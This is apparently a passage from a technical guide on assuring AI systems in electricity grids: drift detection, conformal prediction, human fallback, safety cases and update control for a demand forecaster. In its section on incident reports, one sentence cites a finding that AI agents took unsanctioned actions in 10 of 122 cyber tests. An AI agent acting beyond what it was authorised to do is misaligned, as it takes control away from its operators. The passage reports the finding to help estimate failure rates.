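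The simplest check compares each input with the operating domain. A forecast low of −12°C fails this check if the domain ends at −8°C. But a combination of inputs can be unusual even when each is within its range. A temperature of 35°C and demand of 27,000 MW might each be familiar, but together, at 6 p.m. on a weekday, they suggest a faulty meter. One way to catch this is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a set of inputs is from the average, allowing for how the inputs usually vary together. Another is to train several models and raise an alarm when their predictions disagree.

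*OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) tested eight detectors on software that lands a simulated spacecraft. It applied nine kinds of disturbance and measured how often each detector gave a false alarm when its threshold was set to catch 95% of the disturbed time steps. The table shows the lowest false-alarm rate any detector achieved for seven of the disturbances.

| Disturbance | False alarms when catching 95% |
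|---|---|
| Random noise in the readings | 0% |
| Sudden change of regime | 0.6% |
| Change in the strength of the craft's dynamics | 17% |
| Gradual drift | 49% |
| Stuck actuator | 51% |
| Change in dynamics that depends on the action taken | 76% |
| Delayed readings | 85% |

No detector was best for every disturbance. The detector with the lowest average false-alarm rate still flagged 38% of normal time steps. Small changes were also much harder to detect than large ones. When the strength of the dynamics changed, that detector's false-alarm rate was 17% at the highest severity and 70% at the lowest.

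A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but delays the real ones. Mittag and colleagues also tested that detector with its threshold set to the highest score it had given to normal data. It then took an average of 272 steps out of a possible 334 to raise an alarm, and it never raised one for one kind of disturbance.

The error rates from a spacecraft game illustrate what false alarms could mean for a utility, though they do not show how well a detector would work on a power grid. Suppose a detector catches 95% of extreme days and gives a false alarm on 38% of ordinary ones. In a year with 10 extreme days and 355 ordinary ones, it would catch nine or ten of the extreme days but raise about 135 false alarms, and operators would soon stop taking it seriously.

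Detection is much easier when engineers have examples of what they are looking for. *Protection-Oriented Assessment of Machine Learning-Based Fault Detection in Power Systems* (2026) describes a model trained to recognize electrical faults. The researchers set a limit on false trips, then used separate validation data to choose the threshold that missed the fewest faults within that limit. In testing, the false-trip rate was 0.079%, and the model missed 2.11% of cases at the onset of a fault but only 0.007% once the fault had developed. A utility could limit false alarms about unfamiliar weather in the same way, but it would have few examples for measuring how often the detector missed such weather.

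Forecasts can also be wrong when the inputs are familiar. If thousands of homes replace gas boilers with heat pumps, electricity demand on a −5°C night rises, but the detector's inputs look the same as before. The monitor therefore also needs to track recent forecast errors. A common method, the cumulative sum, adds up the part of each day's error that exceeds an allowance and raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold. If the allowance is 500 MW and forecasts suddenly become 1,500 MW too low every day, the total grows by 1,000 MW a day. The alarm comes after three days with a threshold of 3,000 MW, or after six with a threshold of 6,000 MW.

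*Outage Identification from Electricity Market Data* (2026) measured the trade-off between false alarms and detection delay. It used a cumulative sum to detect power line or plant outages in simulated market data from a PJM system. One threshold gave a false alarm about once every 250 hours. Across the thresholds tested, the median delay in detecting a real outage ranged from 1.3 to 7.7 hours, and thresholds that gave fewer false alarms had longer delays.

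### What conformal prediction guarantees

Instead of classifying a day as familiar or unfamiliar, a utility can widen the forecast's prediction interval to reflect past errors. Conformal prediction does this with a mathematical guarantee. The engineers take n past forecasts for days that they kept out of training, calculate how far demand exceeded each forecast, and sort the errors from smallest to largest. To get a margin that tomorrow's demand should stay within 90% of the time, they take the error at position

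⌈0.9 × (n + 1)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 past errors, this is the 90th. Tomorrow's error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so there is a 90% chance that it is no larger than the 90th past error. This works for any forecasting model, though a poor model gets wider margins.

The argument requires the past days and tomorrow to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of their errors is equally likely. That is a reasonable assumption for a mild January day when the record contains many like it, but it is false for the first −18°C night after ten mild winters, because the forecaster's error that night is likely to be larger than any in the record.

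Even when the guarantee holds, it applies only to the average over all days, which can again hide poor coverage in extreme weather. With 90% coverage, demand stays within the margin on 328.5 of 365 days. Suppose the year has 10 extreme days and demand stays within the margin on only five of them. It then does so on 323.5 of the 355 ordinary days, a coverage of 91.1%.

Engineers can calculate a separate margin for cold days, but they have few cold days to base it on. With ten past errors, the 90% margin is already the largest of the ten, and those ten days may come from only two cold spells.

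The same shortage of data limits how much coverage can be guaranteed. The forecaster's target of one failing day in 3,650 would require at least 3,649 past daily errors, or about ten years of data. With fewer, the formula gives a rank larger than the number of errors, so the method cannot guarantee that coverage with any finite margin. The grid changes over ten years, so the oldest errors are no longer exchangeable with tomorrow's.

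Adaptive methods drop the assumption of exchangeability and adjust the margin as errors come in. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, start from a target miss rate, here 10%, and update the rate used to calculate each day's margin:

new rate = old rate + γ × (0.10 − miss)

where miss is 1 if demand exceeded the margin and 0 if it did not, and γ sets the speed of adjustment. If γ is 0.02, each miss lowers the rate by 1.8 percentage points, which widens the margin, and each success raises it by 0.2 points.

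In a severe cold spell, lowering the rate from 10% to 1% would take five misses in a row, and by then the cold spell might be over. The margin would then stay too wide for weeks, because returning to 10% takes 45 successes. A larger γ reacts faster but makes the margin swing widely after every ordinary miss. Gibbs and Candès prove that the average miss rate approaches the target over time in any weather, but with γ at 0.02 their bound still allows a miss rate of almost 23% over the first year. The method suits gradual changes, such as the growth of data centers, much better than a sudden freeze.

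### Why duplicates fail together

A utility might hope to avoid these problems by running two forecasting models and using one as a check on the other. If each fails 1% of the time and the failures are independent, both fail together once in 10,000 forecasts. But suppose 10% of each model's failures have a cause that affects both, such as a bad weather feed. The chance that both fail is then

0.1 × 0.01 + (0.9 × 0.01)² = 0.00108

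or about once in 900 forecasts, which is 11 times as often. Nearly all of that comes from the shared cause. A third model with the same shared cause would improve the figure only to about once in 1,000. Halving the share of common failures to 5% would do more, reducing joint failures to about once in 1,700.

The April study of record-breaking weather found that AI weather models tend to make errors on the same events. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned the same biases from their shared training data.

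*Synergistic Simplex* (2026) makes the same point about autonomous vehicles and other machines, where duplicating a learned component does not protect against design faults that the copies share. It recommends backups that use different algorithms or different kinds of sensors. A demand forecaster's backup could be a similar-day method that uses temperatures from a physics-based weather forecast. If the forecaster and its backup received the same faulty temperatures, using a different algorithm would help little.

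### People as the fallback

The ASTM standard allows a person to be the fallback or the part of the system that needs monitoring. In May 2016, an F-16 student pilot lost consciousness in a tight turn over Arizona, and the aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The instructor, flying nearby, radioed three times for the student to recover. During the third call, an automatic system rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground, according to Hobbs and colleagues.

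How much a person can help depends on the time available. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, distinguish four kinds of oversight for infrastructure:

- **No person in the loop:** the AI acts alone within fixed limits, for example when it balances power within milliseconds.
- **Supervision:** the AI acts, and a person can interrupt or override it.
- **Approval:** the AI cannot act until a person agrees, for example when restoring service after a blackout.
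- **Command:** people set the goals and limits, especially in a crisis.

One argument for leaving high-consequence decisions to people is that AI may fail in situations its designers did not foresee. But stress and too much information also impair human judgment in a crisis, so the human fallback may be least reliable at the same times as the AI.

NERC says that operators should make the final decision. In its survey, 53% of respondents thought they would know when the AI was wrong. This measures their confidence, not how many errors they would catch. A utility could measure the latter by inserting wrong advice into control-room simulator exercises and counting how often operators notice.

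Experiments in other fields give reason for caution about relying on automated warnings. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), students monitored instruments in a simulated flight, some with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to point out an event, its users missed it 41% of the time, although their instruments showed it correctly. Students without the aid missed only 3% of the same events. The aid had led its users to check the instruments less.

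Training can reduce this effect. In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (2008), Bahner, Hüper and Manzey asked 24 people to diagnose faults in a simulated industrial process with an automated aid. Those who had seen the aid fail during training checked its advice more thoroughly afterward, though the training did not eliminate the problem. Operators rarely see a reliable forecaster fail, and those who never have are in the same position as the participants who had not seen the aid fail.

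The design of the display also matters. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested several ways of presenting AI advice about meals to 199 people. Designs that made people think before accepting the advice, such as by asking for their own decision first, reduced over-reliance compared with simply showing an explanation. People also liked those designs least, so a utility that chose a display based on operators' preferences could pick one that leads to more over-reliance.

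Another approach is to show operators several options. GridOptions, a decision-support tool for grid control rooms, presents evidence for and against a range of actions, whereas other tools give one recommendation to accept or reject. Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues argue in *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* that this approach draws on operators' expertise and makes them less likely to trust the tool too much or too little. They also describe a proposed assistant that warns operators in advance when its confidence is low, giving them time to understand the problem before they need to act.

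The time people need varies widely. *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017) reports that 26 drivers in a simulator took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take back control from an automated car when there was no emergency. A design based on the average would leave the slowest drivers without enough time. None of these experiments involved grid operators, who have more complex tasks and more training, so a utility would need to measure takeover times in its own control room. The microgrid's switch had nine thousandths of a second to act, which is too short for even a trained person to take its place.

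### A fallback for the demand forecaster

The demand forecaster leaves much more time to respond because operators schedule plants the day before. A monitor can compare the morning's weather forecast with the operating domain and still give a person hours to act. Switching to the fallback comes too late if the warning arrives after the slowest plants needed to start. If those plants need 12 hours and demand peaks at 7 a.m., an alarm at 9 p.m. the night before leaves operators with only fast-starting plants and emergency purchases.

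The fallback could be the similar-day method from the earlier cold-spell tests. It stayed within the 3,000 MW reserve at −15°C, where the AI forecaster did not, but fell 3,300 MW short at −18°C. It therefore needs extra reserve on the coldest nights. Allowing for weather forecasts that are 2°C too warm, the utility might use these rules:

| Condition the day before | Response |
|---|---|
| Forecast low of −8°C or colder | Switch to the similar-day forecast |
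| Forecast low of −12°C or colder | Switch, and schedule 1,000 MW of extra reserve |
| Any weather feed more than six hours old | Switch, using temperatures from another supplier |
| Alarm from the cumulative sum of recent errors | Operators review the forecast and decide how much reserve to add |

On the −18°C night, when demand reached 49,000 MW, the similar-day method would have predicted 45,700 MW. With the normal reserve, the utility would have had 48,700 MW available and been 300 MW short. The extra 1,000 MW would have covered the gap with 700 MW to spare.

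A monitor that only compared this forecast with the AI's 44,500 MW would probably have missed the danger. The two were 1,200 MW apart, because neither method had data on the heat pumps' backup elements. The temperature rule works here because it does not depend on either model detecting a problem.

Separate thresholds also limit the cost of false alarms. Switching forecasts costs almost nothing, and at −9°C the similar-day method was less accurate than the AI, but its error was still well within the reserve. But by the earlier figures, extra reserve costs $500,000 a day, and a shortage costs $20 million. If the forecast low reaches −12°C on two days a year, the extra reserve costs $10 million over ten years and pays for itself if it prevents one shortage in 20 years. Adding it at −8°C instead, on 15 days a year, would cost $75 million over ten years, and it would have to prevent almost four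 shortages in that time to pay for itself. A detector with 135 false alarms a year would waste about $67 million annually if each one triggered the extra reserve.

The utility should also decide in advance when to return to the AI forecaster, for example after two consecutive days with a forecast low above −6°C. Otherwise, operators could switch methods every day during a week of lows around −8°C.

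A standard could let operators add reserve at any time but require a second person's agreement to ignore an alarm. Operators would keep the final say, but it would be harder for one tired person to dismiss a warning just because the last five were false.

The similar-day program should run every day, and staff should check its output against actual demand. If it ran only in severe cold, the utility might not discover until the coldest night in ten years that a change to the weather feed had broken it months earlier.

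## Assembling the safety argument and keeping it valid after updates

A utility that has followed these steps will have a failure-rate target, results from past storms, a proof about its neural network and a fallback. Someone still has to decide whether these justify using the system. An assurance case sets out the reasoning behind that decision so that other people can check it. Engineers call an assurance case about safety a safety case.

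A safety case consists of claims, evidence and the arguments that connect them. One claim might be that the forecaster switches to its fallback before severe cold arrives. The evidence might be a replay of 200 winter days on which it switched in time. The argument explains why the replay is a fair test, for example because it includes every cold front on record and uses the weather forecasts that operators had at the time. A reader who disagrees can point to the step they think fails.

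### The six stages of AMLAS

Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, describe a method from the University of York for building the part of a safety case that covers a machine-learning model. It has six stages:

1. Scoping: engineers work out how the model could contribute to a hazard and how much of the protection it must provide. A good fallback reduces the model's share.
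2. Requirements: they turn that share into something measurable, including at least one requirement for performance and one for robustness.
3. Data: they specify what the data must contain and check that it does.
4. Learning: they train the model and record why they chose its design.
5. Verification: they test the model on data that its developers have not used, or prove limits on its output.
6. Deployment: they connect the model to the real system, predict what errors it will make, and monitor the assumptions behind the earlier stages.

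Each stage produces part of the argument, and a bad result can send engineers back to an earlier stage. The data stage would have exposed the forecaster's main weakness before training. AMLAS requires data to be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced, and data from ten winters in which the temperature never fell below −8°C are incomplete for a grid where it can fall to −18°C. Hawkins and colleagues give a medical example of unbalanced data: a model for detecting kidney failure whose training patients were 93.6% male.

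AMLAS covers only the machine-learning component and takes the acceptable level of risk as given. It is mainly for models that finish learning before they enter service, so it fits the forecaster better than a controller that learns by trial and error. A complete safety case also has to show that the model's behavior in service still meets the requirements, but AMLAS leaves most of that to other guidance.

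### UL 4600 and the CIGRE process

UL 4600 is a US standard for judging safety cases. Its third edition, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), applies to vehicles that drive without human supervision, so a utility could adapt parts of it but not apply it as written. The standard lists topics that a safety case must address but sets no performance criteria or pass mark. Manufacturers can use any reasonable method to look for hazards, but they must log the ones they find.

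CIGRE, an international association of power engineers, has published a process designed for grids. Vogt, Brosinsky and colleagues (2026) divide the work into requirement specifications, offline development and supervised online operation, with criteria for moving from one stage to the next. Their example is an AI system that chooses settings for a grid's protection equipment. For the forecaster, moving to offline development might require a written operating domain and a definition of failure. Moving to online operation might require the forecaster and its fallback to handle every past cold spell without a failure. During online operation, staff would review each forecast before using it.

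AMLAS helps engineers write a safety case, and UL 4600 helps an assessor judge one. The gates are the most useful addition for a utility because they let someone stop a project that is under commercial pressure.

### A short case for the forecaster

Suppose the vendor has frozen the forecaster at version 7, and the utility has adopted the fallback rules for cold nights. The safety argument's top-level claim is that demand will exceed the forecast plus the scheduled reserve on no more than one day in ten years.

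Version 7 handles this within its operating domain. The fallback takes over in colder weather or when a weather feed is late, so the safety case has to cover both. The results below are invented.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Weakest point |
|---|---|---|
| Version 7 is accurate enough within its domain | 20 failing days in 1,000 simulated years; two years of service without a failure | The simulator may lack a cause of failure |
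| One faulty weather station cannot shift the forecast by more than 800 MW | Proofs from two independently written verifiers | Several stations could be wrong at once |
| The switch comes before the slowest plants must start | Replay of ten winters of archived weather forecasts | A cold front that the weather forecast misses |
| The fallback and extra reserve are enough in severe cold | Four past cold spells without a failure | Too few cold spells |
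| The version in service is the one that engineers tested | Daily check of the model file's digital fingerprint | The vendor must allow the check |

The safety case must list the fourth sub-claim as a gap in the evidence. The target allows five failing days in 50 years, and the simulation suggests that ordinary weather will account for one of them, which leaves four for severe cold. Four severe cold spells per decade would make 20 in 50 years, so the fallback may fail in no more than 20% of them. Four cold spells without a failure are compatible with a failure probability of up to 53%. Showing that the probability is no more than 20% would take 14 cold spells without a failure, or about 35 years.

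Even the four cold spells are not an independent test of the extra 1,000 MW of reserve, because the utility chose that amount after seeing how far the similar-day method fell short in them.

The case should therefore state that nobody has shown that the system meets its target in severe cold. The utility can still use the forecaster if a named manager accepts this risk in writing. It could also increase the extra reserve it schedules on the coldest nights from 1,000 MW to 2,000 MW. If the second 1,000 MW costs as much as the first, this would add about $1 million a year.

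### Why an update can void the evidence

All of this evidence applies to one version of the model, on today's grid and with today's data. Retraining changes the network's weights, and the proof about faulty weather stations applies only to the old weights, so engineers have to run the verifiers again even after a small change. The test results no longer apply either, because a new version can be more accurate on average but less accurate in the cold. Alarm thresholds set from version 7's errors may not suit version 8. The tests of the similar-day method remain valid because that method does not use the network.

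A changed data feed can do as much damage even if the software stays the same. Suppose a new weather supplier's summer temperatures are 1°C lower than the old supplier's. On a hot weekday, the forecast would drop by about 1,600 MW, more than half the reserve. The proof would still hold, because the weights and the permitted inputs are the same, but the accuracy test results would no longer be valid. If the fallback used the same feed, its forecasts would drop as well.

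Silent changes are the hardest to manage, because the utility does not know that its evidence no longer applies. A vendor that runs the model on its own servers can replace it overnight. The utility can catch many such changes by sending the model the same 50 sets of inputs every morning and comparing the forecasts with stored ones. If the forecaster is deterministic, any difference means something has changed. A language model's answers vary even when nothing has changed, so the utility would have to compare success rates over many runs.

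The evidence can also become invalid when nobody has updated anything, as *Technical Report on Resilient and Secure Large-Scale Energy Internet Systems* (2026) warns. The grid is outside the operating domain once new data centers add more than 500 MW of demand.

### What CIP-010 requires

Ampyx Cyber claims that a vendor can update a model without touching the configuration baseline that utilities keep under CIP-010-4, NERC's standard for managing changes to important grid computers. NERC's *Cyber Security — Configuration Change Management and Vulnerability Assessments* (2024), a marked-up draft of the next version, includes the old text. The baseline lists five things:

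- the operating system or firmware
- commercial or open-source software, including its version
- custom software
- network ports that other computers can reach
- security patches

The claim is correct for a model that runs on the vendor's servers, because none of these items changes on the utility's computers. It is too broad for software that the utility has installed. If version 8 of the forecaster arrives as a new release of an installed program, the baseline changes and the utility must authorize and document the update. The standard is unclear about an installed program that downloads a new weights file and keeps its old version number. It does not mention models, but an auditor might count the file as custom software.

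Even when an update counts as a change to the baseline, the required checks cover only whether it has weakened security controls such as passwords and malware protection, so a version that forecast demand 4,500 MW too low could pass.

The next version, CIP-010-5, will not close this gap. FERC approved it in *Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026). It drops the baseline list because such a list suits virtual machines poorly. Utilities will instead have to authorize changes that alter how a security control behaves. They must also check that new software is genuine and intact, where the vendor gives them a way to do so. This check would help against a tampered update, but not against a genuine update that is faulty. According to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions* (2026), the new rules take effect in 2028, though utilities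 can adopt them earlier.

CIP-010 may not cover a day-ahead forecaster, because the standard centers on systems whose failure would affect the grid within 15 minutes, along with equipment that protects them or shares their network. A utility therefore has to get most of its protection from the contract. Ampyx Cyber suggests keeping a record of each model's identifier, version date, release notes, validation results and rollback decision. It also recommends contract terms that give the utility notice of new features and a way to turn them off.

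### Releasing an update in steps

Shadow operation is a good first step for a new forecaster. For example, version 8 receives live data while operators continue to use version 7. Demand hardly depends on which forecast the operators read, so engineers can score both versions against actual demand the next day.

If version 8 ran in shadow for sixty days without a failure, that would show, with 95% confidence, only that it fails on no more than about 18 days a year. The shadow period is more useful for finding ordinary faults, such as a feed that arrives late or a temperature in the wrong units. Before the switch, version 8 also needs to repeat the tests on cold spells and simulated weather.

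Operators cannot try a new regional forecast on a few customers first. They could instead spend a month scheduling plants to meet the higher of the old and new versions' forecasts, which costs some money for idle plants but protects against one version forecasting too low. They should also avoid switching versions just before winter.

With batteries, the utility can release an update more gradually. Suppose it has 100 batteries that can each charge or discharge at 50 MW. If a faulty update makes a battery charge when it should discharge, the grid's balance shifts by 100 MW. Thirty batteries with the same fault could use up the 3,000 MW reserve. The utility might therefore update two batteries first, then expand to ten in total, and stay well below 30 until the new version has worked through a period of high demand. Thapa and colleagues use the term "bounded deployment" for limiting an AI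 system's authority and connections in this way, with human approval and a way to restore the previous state.

Rollback, or returning to the previous version, has to work before a deadline. On the invented grid, operators need the old version's forecast by 7 p.m. to start the slowest plants in time for the next morning's peak. The utility should rehearse rollback, because an old version that depends on a discontinued weather feed will not run. If the vendor hosts the model, the contract has to require the vendor to keep the old version available. The old version can also be outside its limits, for example if data centers have opened since it was trained. In that case, operators should use the similar-day forecast.

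### Re-test triggers and incident reports

The safety case should list the events after which engineers must repeat some of the tests. For the forecaster, these could include any new weights, a change of weather supplier, new large customers totaling 500 MW, a new use for the forecast, or an alarm from the monitor that tracks recent errors. A new use matters even if the model is the same, because moving from advice to automatic control invalidates any argument that relied on an operator's review.

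UL 4600 requires manufacturers to track safety performance indicators, which are measurements that show whether the claims in a safety case still hold, and to act when an indicator crosses its limit. In *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*, Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024) argue that the reason a given indicator contributes to safety often goes unstated. They propose writing that reason into the safety argument and adding "meta" indicators that check whether the first set is working.

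Near misses make good indicators because they are more common than failures. Suppose the simulation predicts that demand will exceed the forecast by more than 2,000 MW on three days a year. If this happens on eight days, the prediction is probably wrong, since a correct prediction would be followed by eight or more such days in only about 1% of years. The calculation treats the days as independent, so engineers should count a week-long cold spell as one event. A meta-indicator could be the number of large errors that occurred without warning from the other indicators.

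When the forecaster fails, existing reporting rules may not apply. Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization* (2026) reports that one cyber incident at a US utility can require reports to several federal agencies, each with its own deadline and definition. A forecast that is badly wrong without any intrusion is probably not a cyber incident, so the utility might not have to report it under those rules, in which case other utilities with the same model would learn nothing from the failure.

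A useful report would include the model version, the inputs, the forecast, any changes that operators made and the actual demand. It should also include how often the system ran without a problem. According to Ampyx Cyber, the UK AI Security Institute reported in August 2026 that AI agents had taken unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 cyber tests, and that staff contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. Readers can use those figures to estimate a failure rate and judge the response, which they couldn't do from a description of the worst case alone. Logging has to start before an incident occurs, and Al-Refai and colleagues recommend making the logs tamper-evident.

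### Confirmation bias and recorded doubts

An engineer whose job is to argue that a system is safe will tend to look for evidence that it is. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has criticized safety cases for encouraging this confirmation bias. Someone writing a safety case for the forecaster could cite two years without a failure, a low average error and four cold spells survived. Each statement would be true, but a busy manager might not ask whether those two years were cold enough to test the forecaster.

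According to *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), UL 4600 lets the people writing a safety case define what "safe" means in it. The standard's long lists of unusual conditions they should consider are meant to compensate for this freedom.

Supporters of assurance cases reply that reviewers should write down reasons why each claim might be false, then test them. Safety engineers call these reasons "defeaters." For the forecaster, they might include:

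- The two years of service were mild. Temperature records confirm this, so the service record cannot support any claim about severe cold.
- Operators will ignore the switch to the fallback after a few false alarms. The utility can test this in control-room exercises.
- The similar-day method also lacks data on heat pumps. Engineers can compare its forecasts with a calculation of how much heat buildings lose.

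Unresolved doubts stay in the safety case, where the manager who approves it will see them. This is a good reply only if the reviewers want to find problems. Otherwise, a development team could fill the list with doubts it already knows how to answer.

A utility can measure how thorough its reviewers are by planting errors in the safety case. Suppose they find 6 of 10 planted errors and 12 genuine ones. If both kinds are equally hard to find, the 12 are about 60% of the genuine errors, so about eight remain. Genuine errors are probably harder to find, which would mean more than eight remain.

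### Whether assurance cases improve safety

There is little direct evidence on whether safety cases make systems safer. A fair test would compare similar systems with and without a safety case, and it would need to be large because serious accidents are rare. Britain has required safety cases for offshore oil and gas platforms since the 1990s, following the Piper Alpha disaster, which killed 167 people in 1988. Equipment, inspection and management changed in the same period, so it is hard to tell how much of any later improvement came from the safety cases. Worked examples such as *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applies AMLAS to a car's emergency braking system for pedestrians, show that engineers can complete such a case, but not that the car is safer as a result.

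The best-known failure of a safety case supports the critics. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. An official review by Charles Haddon-Cave found in 2009 that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, partly because the people preparing it assumed that an aircraft with a long record of service was safe anyway. Having an independent adviser on the project did not prevent the error. This is a strong reason to doubt that a completed safety case is by itself evidence of safety. It does not prove that utilities would do better without safety cases, since a careful one could have found the fault.

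### Prescriptive tests and goal-based arguments

A regulator could instead prescribe a test with a fixed pass mark, such as no shortfall above 3,000 MW in a set of past cold spells. VSL, the Dutch measurement institute, is working with European partners on a uniform framework for testing data analysis methods on electricity grids, including forecasts of congestion on local networks. Uniform tests make competing products comparable, and an auditor can check the result without expertise in machine learning. But vendors can tune their models to a known test, and a test written for mild winters and gas heating will miss the effect of heat pumps.

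Goal-based rules state what a system must achieve and leave the developer to argue, in a safety case, that it does. The safety case can cover local hazards that no standard test includes, but auditing it takes someone who understands machine learning, power grids and safety engineering. UL 4600 requires an independent assessor, who may work for the developer. According to *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, the assessor mainly checks that the case is complete and traceable, while experts within the development team assess its technical substance. An assessor could therefore approve a case that has evidence for every claim, even if that evidence is poor.

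The two approaches can work together. According to *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021), a draft of UL 4600 required developers to report at least the rates of missed objects and false detections as evidence that a vehicle's perception works. A grid standard could require every forecaster's safety case to include its misses and false alarms in severe cold, and leave the rest of the argument to the utility.

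Small utilities would find it very hard to produce a full safety case. AMLAS results in 34 pieces of documented evidence. At two working days each, they would take one engineer more than three months, and redoing them all for quarterly updates would take 272 working days a year, more than one person works. Most updates would not require redoing everything, but a water company with two engineers could not keep up with even a fraction of that work.

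Vendors could do much of this work once for all their customers, since the evidence about training data, learning and verification is largely the same for each. Each utility would still have to write the parts that depend on its own network, such as the operating domain, the fallback and the re-test triggers. Several small utilities could share the cost of an outside assessor for the vendor's part. That part deserves the closest review, because a mistake in it would affect every utility that relies on it.

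The amount of evidence required should also depend on what the AI can do. Al-Refai and colleagues favor graded certification, as in aviation, where more serious consequences of failure require more evidence. A model that helps a small water company plan pipe repairs might need only a standard test and a page of known limits, while one that opens and closes valves by itself would need a full safety case. If a utility cannot afford a full safety case, it can keep the model in an advisory role.
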